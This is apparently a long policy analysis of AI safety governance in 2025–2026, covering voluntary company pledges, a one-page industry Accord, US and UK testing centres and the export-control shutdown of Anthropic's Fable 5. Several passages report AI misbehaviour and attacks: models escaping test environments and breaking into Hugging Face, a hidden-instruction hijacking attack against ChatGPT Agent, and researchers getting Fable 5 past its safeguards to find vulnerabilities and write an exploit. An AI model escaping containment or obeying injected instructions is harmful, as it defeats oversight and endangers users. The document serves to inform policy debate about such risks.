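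China's government leads the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presented the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of depending on a few American companies. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand through such partnerships.

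A government that can choose between American and Chinese partners may get cheaper computing or better access to models. Safety could also be part of the deal, but a company that asks for strict safeguards risks losing the customer to a competitor that does not. These partnerships also do little to connect the United States and China, since OpenAI presented its programme as an alternative to authoritarian AI and said it would coordinate with the US government.

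### Could companies pass safety knowledge between rivals?

The best argument for involving companies is that they usually learn about an accident first. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, neither government could have warned the other until someone at OpenAI or Hugging Face explained what had happened. The speed of an official hotline therefore depends on how quickly companies report accidents. Developers in both countries also face many of the same engineering problems, and a better way to contain a model does not necessarily make the model more capable.

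The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued before the September talks that recent incidents made it urgent for the two governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI and begin to consider moderating the pace of its development. If they hold these discussions, they will need people who understand how AI systems get out of control, most of whom work for AI developers.

But companies have trouble being neutral messengers. American developers want to protect trade secrets and slow their Chinese competitors, and the US government can restrict what they export. Chinese companies depend on a government that may want to see whatever they receive. Semafor reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opposed even official talks, partly because he expected them to involve theft of intellectual property. A company that shared technical details directly with a Chinese laboratory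 could expect much more suspicion.

How serious these objections are depends on what a company wants to share. A notice that a model has escaped, including its route and the systems it reached, can help a rival protect itself without teaching it much about building a better model. A detailed test for biological weapons skills is riskier, because someone could use it to improve a model's skills. Sharing access to an unreleased model is riskier still. A company could report an escape to its own government, which would pass the notice on through the planned channel. This would be slower than a direct call between laboratories but would not require either government to trust a foreign company.

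The receiving government would still have to decide what to believe. Beijing would find an American company's report of its own failure fairly credible, but it would need independent evidence before believing the company's warning about a Chinese competitor's model.

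## Safety pledges made to governments

AI companies made large joint safety pledges to the White House in July 2023, to Britain and South Korea in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking these pledges, which cost money to keep, so it is unclear why a profit-seeking company would sign one.

### Why companies promise what no law requires

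A pledge can pay for itself if it makes a law less likely. Considering only this benefit, a company gains when:

cost of the pledge < fall in the chance of a law × cost of the law

Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 60% chance of passing, so the company expects to lose $60 million. If a safety pledge costs $20 million and cuts the chance of the law to 30%, the expected loss falls to 20 + 30 = $50 million, and the company gains $10 million by pledging. If the pledge only cut the chance to 45%, it would reduce the expected cost of the law by $15 million, which is less than the pledge costs.

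Companies that don't sign also benefit when a law becomes less likely. Suppose five companies face this law and each signature lowers the chance that it passes by six percentage points. A company that signed alone would save $6 million and spend $20 million, so no company would sign alone. If all five sign, each saves $30 million, for a net gain of $10 million. This may be why companies usually make these pledges together, at an event where each can see who else is signing.

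Signing a pledge also costs less than keeping it, so fear of legislation is a weak reason to keep a pledge that outsiders cannot check. If nobody checks, the company in the example can sign, do nothing and gain the full $30 million. Suppose getting caught would raise the chance of a law back to 60%, which would cost the company $30 million. Breaking the promise saves $20 million, so the company will keep it only if the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds.

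A pledge may also save a company money without making a law less likely, because legislators may copy the pledge into the law. If this cut the cost of following the law from $100 million to $60 million, and the chance of the law passing stayed at 60%, the company's expected cost would fall from $60 million to $56 million, including $20 million for the pledge.

Companies also have other motives for signing. A good reputation for safety helps them hire researchers and get along with regulators. A company that already spends heavily on safety would like its rivals to spend as much. Some executives are sincerely worried about what they are building. It is hard to tell from a signature which motive a company has, but one worried about its rivals' models should want someone to check whether those rivals keep their promises.

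### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the July 2023 commitments. Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and five others followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
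- protect the weights of unreleased models;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- research AI's risks to society;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

At first the promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could release weaker models without breaking its promises. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

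The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the Biden White House presented them as a step towards an executive order and legislation. The order came that October and built on the pledges, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the pledges.

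Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the total later reached 20. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to publish a framework explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risks enough. This goes further than the 2023 commitments, which did not require companies to stop development or deployment.

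### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

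The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Security for model weights was the weakest area, and eleven companies got no points for it. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right, because the best three companies each got two of the three available points, and the other two that scored got at most one each. The total is therefore at most eight points out of 48, or 17%.

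Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either and mostly got those points automatically.

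These scores measure what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting. A company with excellent security might have said nothing about it to avoid helping thieves. The study also cannot show what companies would have done without the pledge. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments before they signed.

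The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments had not fully kept them. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework. Mistral, the leading European developer, and all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not.

Publishing a framework kept only part of the promise, because the framework could still be too vague to limit the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from the other eleven would have scored 54%, so unattainable standards do not fully explain the low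 scores.

The frameworks scored close to zero on finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance, and none scored above 25% on defining how much risk was acceptable. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes it almost impossible to say that a company has broken its promise. One reason for caution is that SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

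The researchers scored only what the frameworks contained, so a company that ignored its own framework could still score well. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the report on test results that its draft framework had promised. The draft also contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, published in August.

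Companies have also retreated from their promises to stop. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but outside experts assigned the index's grades, and anyone can compare the old and new policies. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so competition was more likely to weaken this part of the Seoul commitments than any other. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes a similar argument about investors, whose money even a safety-minded company needs to stay at the frontier.

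### The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). They also complained that Google would not confirm whether UK AISI, the British government's testing body, had examined the model.

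Google denied breaking any commitment. It said UK AISI and other outsiders had tested the model, and it had called the March release a "preview", with a full report to follow the final version. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their definition makes more sense, because a safety report is most useful before people use a model. But the Seoul commitments did not specify when a model counts as deployed, so it is hard to say Google clearly broke them.

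Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed to Google's 2023 promises to the Biden administration, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). A similar argument arose when OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". If a pledge doesn't define its main terms or name anyone to interpret them, the company that made it usually decides what it means.

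### How the Accord came about

The Accord began as a conversation at the state dinner for Xi Jinping in September 2026, where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. They discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the large AI companies could all accept before their next meeting with President Trump.

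Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped persuade them to support it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text before the executives met Trump for lunch at the White House on 29 September, about a week after the dinner. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The evidence is fairly good for something that happened in private. All the sources are anonymous, but Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* that Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

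Zuckerberg had an advantage in writing the first draft, because everyone else was then editing his text. Nothing in the Accord would stop Meta from publishing a model's weights or give officials the power to block a release. The Accord asks companies to monitor their models after release but does not explain how a developer that publishes its weights should do this.

Johnson predicted that the lunch would be remembered as one of the most historic gatherings ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, telling reporters that how to deal with AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

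### Who signed, and their record on earlier pledges

Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI signed the Accord with Trump. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

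None of these reports explains why they did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both earlier pledges and had published safety frameworks, so they are unlikely to object to pledges in general. If the Accord makes a law less likely, they will also benefit, without paying for an auditor.

The six companies that signed have very different records:

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Safety framework, overall | Safety framework, governance only | Future of Life Institute grade, July 2026 |
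|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 12% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | 23% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 16% | F |

The governance scores from Stelling and colleagues are the most relevant to the Accord because they cover most of the same subjects, namely who makes decisions about risk, who checks those decisions and what the board hears about them. Google and Meta scored lowest, so the Accord could require more new work from them than from Anthropic. This is some evidence against the idea that Zuckerberg only wrote down what Meta was already doing.

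### What the companies agreed to

The one-page Accord calls for four layers of controls at each company. At first it had no timetable, but the White House set some dates after a meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the company should do | Dates set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
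| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

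Each layer is there in case the previous one fails. For example, if a model being trained to write software finds a way out of its test environment, the controls should detect the escape and stop it. If they miss it, the internal team should find the fault when it checks the controls. The auditor should notice if the team is careless, and the board committee should overrule managers who want to ignore the auditor because a release is due.

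This protection is weaker if all the layers depend on the same mistaken standard. The auditor assesses whether the controls do what the company intended, so a company could pass the audit with a monitoring system designed to catch only the crudest escapes. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could fix this problem but could also raise antitrust concerns.

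The Accord specifies no penalty for a company that breaks it. It also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can hire its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. California recently created a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring notes, but the Accord does not require companies to use it.

Companies also don't have to publish their auditors' findings. The reports go to the board committee, so if an auditor found a serious fault and the company ignored it, the public might never hear about it. In the earlier example, a company kept its promise only if the chance of getting caught was above two-thirds. Outsiders will probably notice if a company hires no auditor, but they are much less likely to notice if it hires a good one and ignores the advice.

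The Accord is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in that it sets no threshold at which a company has to stop developing or releasing a model. It is stronger in naming people who should do the checking. Most safety frameworks did this badly, and seven of the twelve had scored zero on involving internal auditors.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance is a member, and the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times'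 *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Force is supposed to report to Trump within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. The Force could consider the companies' progress, but it would have almost no time to check how well the new controls work.

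Members of the Force held the 3 December meeting with the companies. They also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This suggests that the Accord is becoming a regular channel for talking about safety, which moves it slightly from a simple pledge towards a joint safety body.

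The Force is unlikely to put much pressure on the companies. Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* said it will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risks. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that he expected rules to develop through dialogue, as in other industries. The Force can be extended beyond 120 days or hand its work to a permanent agency, but neither would let it punish a company for breaking the Accord.

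The Force's charter proposes looking into one binding rule, which would require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their safeguards. Ferguson's role may matter too, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the Accord might be breaking the law, but the FTC would have to find out and decide to bring a case.

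Democrats doubted that the Force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity.

### Do pledges replace laws or prepare for them?

Critics argue that the Accord will take the place of a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Supporters can reply that legislators are better at writing rules for practices that already exist. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", and its text includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

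A pledge that delays a law can harm the public even if companies keep the pledge. Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public, and a pledge would be worth 40 until a law replaced it. Without the pledge, a law with a 60% chance of passing has an expected value of 60. If the pledge cuts that chance to 30%, the expected value is 30 from the law plus 28 from the pledge (70% of 40), or 58 in total. The pledge would have to be worth about 43 to make up for the lower chance of a law. If the pledge did not affect that chance, even a weak one would help.

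Some signs suggest that the Accord was partly meant to head off regulation. Trump had ordered a government review of frontier models in June, and Crowell & Moring describe the Accord as an apparent move in the opposite direction. The FRONTIER Act had been before Congress since July. Zuckerberg discussed regulation with Johnson, who as Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on. But Johnson will lose that power when the Democratic majority takes over in January 2027, and Trahan proposed a stronger version of her bill seven weeks after the signing. The Accord has not stopped the people who were already writing laws, though it may have given undecided legislators a reason to wait.

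The earlier pledges give some support to the other side. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety hoped that the 2023 commitments would lead to binding rules, and they did contribute to Biden's executive order. The Seoul commitments had a longer-lasting effect because they led companies to publish safety frameworks, which are now part of the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework.

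A law built on a pledge can have the same weaknesses as the pledge. A company that faces a fine for violating its own framework has a reason to write one that is hard to violate. The phrase "may consider pausing" was nearly useless when frameworks were voluntary, and now it also protects the company in court. To avoid this, legislators would need to set minimum standards for what a framework contains, not just require companies to follow their own.

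A bill requiring exactly the Accord's four layers would be a good test of what the signatories want. It would add very little work for a company already keeping the Accord, and it would make Microsoft and Amazon do the same work. A signatory might still object to the lawsuits or fines that came with the bill. But if the signatories opposed even a mild version, that would suggest they valued being able to drop the promises later.

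## Government testing centres that depend on company agreements

Safety pledges mostly leave companies to judge their own models. Officials can check those judgements only if the government employs people who know how to test frontier models and the developer gives them access. Britain and the United States each set up a body to do this testing in late 2023. Neither body can force a developer to give it access, but in 2026 other parts of the US government showed that refusing to cooperate could be very expensive for a developer.

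### Mandate, money and staff

Governments set up both centres by executive decision, without dedicated legislation. Rishi Sunak's government created a taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, where several leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. A later government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

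The Biden administration announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week as the summit and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. A body created by executive decision can start work quickly, but the next government can redirect or close it without the legislature's approval.

The US centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at about six times the US centre's. The ratios differ because Transformer counts $15 million for the US centre this year, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund.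 Both imply a British budget of $80–90 million. The $10 million figure is the better guide to what the US centre can plan on, since it can't count on another loan.

Most people who can test frontier models learned how at a company that builds them. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that such people could easily earn more in the private sector and that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty".

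The month before, the House science committee had approved a bill that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times the US centre's | A small team |
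| Testing so far | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Can it demand a model? | No | No |
| Can it block a release? | No | No, but the department it belongs to can use export controls |

The testing totals don't show which centre has done more, because one model can go through several evaluations. According to Transformer, UK AISI seems to have more influence over its own government, although it has no regulatory powers either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's main cybersecurity agency.

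### What companies agree to

After companies promised access to their models at the Bletchley summit, officials still had to negotiate the details with each company separately. Five months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given UK AISI anything close to access before release.

The US centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what the agreements allow but does not reproduce them or list the clauses that changed. The centre may test models before and after release, do research with the companies, and carry out some of the work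 in classified facilities. One stated purpose, helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition", has little to do with whether a model is safe.

A company that signs an agreement gets free testing from experts who may know things it can't legally learn, such as how a particular weapon works. It may find a flaw before an attacker does, and it can tell customers that the government has examined its product. It also gets to know the officials who may later write compulsory tests, and can influence what those tests measure.

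A developer gives up fairly little in return. It can decide which models to submit and when, and it can release a model before the testers have finished or ignore their recommendations. Developers can also stay out altogether; Meta was not among the five companies with agreements in May 2026.

This freedom limits what officials can infer from the results. If a company submits nine models and withholds a tenth, officials learn nothing about the tenth from the nine good reports. In the disclosure models described earlier, officials could solve this by treating silence as evidence of danger, but a centre that relies on companies' goodwill has trouble doing that openly.

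### Testing and feedback

Developers often give the US centre versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions about attacking a power grid, but its safeguards block all but three of those answers. Testers who had only the public version would see a score of 3 and might conclude that the model could answer only those three questions. Testing a version without safeguards would give a score of 60, which shows what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way round its safeguards. The difference between the two scores shows how much protection the safeguards provide when they work.

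Classified facilities help with questions that are secret. An AI researcher may not be able to tell whether a model has described a weapon correctly, and a weapons expert may not be allowed to discuss it on an ordinary computer. The US centre therefore runs the TRAINS Taskforce, whose specialists from several agencies give feedback on national security tests. Evaluators from other agencies may also take part in the testing.

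The centre's more than 40 evaluations include some of advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. NIST did not break the total down by company or separate tests done before release from those done after. The total shows that the agreements led to a good deal of work, but not how often the centre had time to find a problem before customers started using the model.

Agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are particularly difficult to test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so an agent could pass after making a serious mistake along the way. Testers therefore need to examine every step it took.

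After a test, the centre tells the developer what it found. This worked well with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a computer and use websites for its user. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US centre had found two new security flaws in the product. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in ordinary content. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

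This is good evidence that voluntary testing can improve a product, but it was an easy case because OpenAI had good reason to fix the flaws and could do so quickly. The arrangement would face a much harder test if testers found a model too dangerous to sell.

Companies can also report testers' findings in the safety documents they publish with a model. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US centre. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at testing. That may well be true, given its larger staff, but the US centre's findings could also have been classified, or the companies could have left them out.

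### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers. The White House was already considering reviewing new models before release, and an early draft of its executive order would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

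By May the draft executive order was voluntary for companies and gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that companies had asked for 14 days. The White House invited executives to a signing ceremony and then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser.

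President Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June, with the limit cut to 30 days. The other notable change, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), was the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. The shorter limit is fairly strong evidence of industry influence, because the companies had asked for a specific cut and got most of it.

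The text of the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three main steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
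3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The test covers only hacking, so a model could be very good at helping people make biological weapons and still fall below the threshold. The order does not name the US centre. It gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and has them consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director.

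OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order, and Sam Altman said that it "gets the balance right". One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one without a new law from Congress or authority from an existing law, which the order does not invoke. Ten days later, the Commerce Department found that it could take a model off the market under its existing powers over exports.

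### How export controls took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations to use in defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

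On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. The company ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders could check it on most of the models. Over a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

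The government never disclosed a specific threat. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. This suggests that officials were reacting partly to how Anthropic behaved in the discussions, not only to what Fable could do.

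The US centre had little influence on the decision. It seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

Anthropic retrained one of Fable's safeguards so that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new version also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reported that researchers at the US centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". By then the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, so the public had only Anthropic's account of the researchers' views.

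On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had worked with government testers for almost two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. But it made these promises while negotiating over its best products, so they are weak evidence of what it would have volunteered.

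The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they share can lead to enforcement. Suppose a company finds a flaw that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering. Reporting it brings a 30% chance of a shutdown, while getting caught after hiding it brings an 80% chance. Hiding the flaw then carries only an 8% risk of a shutdown. The controls on Fable followed a report by Amazon's researchers, not a disclosure to the US centre, so they don't show that the testing agreements are dangerous for companies, though a cautious lawyer might still advise a client to tell the centre less.

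### OpenAI's delayed release

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied the next day and said publicly that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", starting with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). He added that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term arrangement. The general release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman had written that OpenAI planned an open launch on 26 June, so the request delayed the release by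 13 days.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, but Anthropic's best models had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI had no published standard to cite if it thought the request unreasonable.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a very large customer, and the Pentagon had already used that position against Anthropic. When they could not agree on limits to the military's use of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The label bars defence contractors from using a company's technology, so Anthropic stood to lose business from private companies as well as from the military.

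OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company that refuses the government's terms therefore has to worry that a competitor will accept them.

The state's bargaining power has limits, though. Anthropic went to court instead of giving in, and the Commerce Department kept its testing agreement with Anthropic throughout. Other agencies were still willing to buy from the company. In September 2026 it was offering them its newer Fable 5.1 model, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*.

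### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order, the export controls and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to a licensing system, although none of them would on its own. Officials decided which models needed review, who could use them early and when everyone else could. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reaches the same conclusion and adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a licence.

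The description fits June 2026 fairly well. OpenAI waited for official approval before a general release, and the government had just shown what it could do to a company that displeased it. However, an ordinary licence also has published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. The informal system lacks these, so a company can't tell in advance whether it will pass. A normal licensing law might leave developers freer.

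It is harder to say whether the system lasted. The administration and leading companies agreed on the voluntary framework in August, but it was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Two episodes in one month could have been an improvised reaction to a frightening new kind of model. The evidence of licensing would be clear if a company released a covered model against officials' wishes and suffered for it, or if companies routinely waited for approval.

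Some critics of the process do not object to the government having such a power. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries mainly about favouritism, since a president could secretly approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. He gives the example of an administration making the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner before an election.

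The Atlantic Council proposes keeping an emergency power, but officials would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and notify congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The Commerce Department could restrict a model only after a written finding by the US centre. The 30-day limit would have made no difference to Fable 5, which was back after 19 days, but the written finding might have, because officials would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than the weaker models that could do the same things.

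### Who controls the US centre

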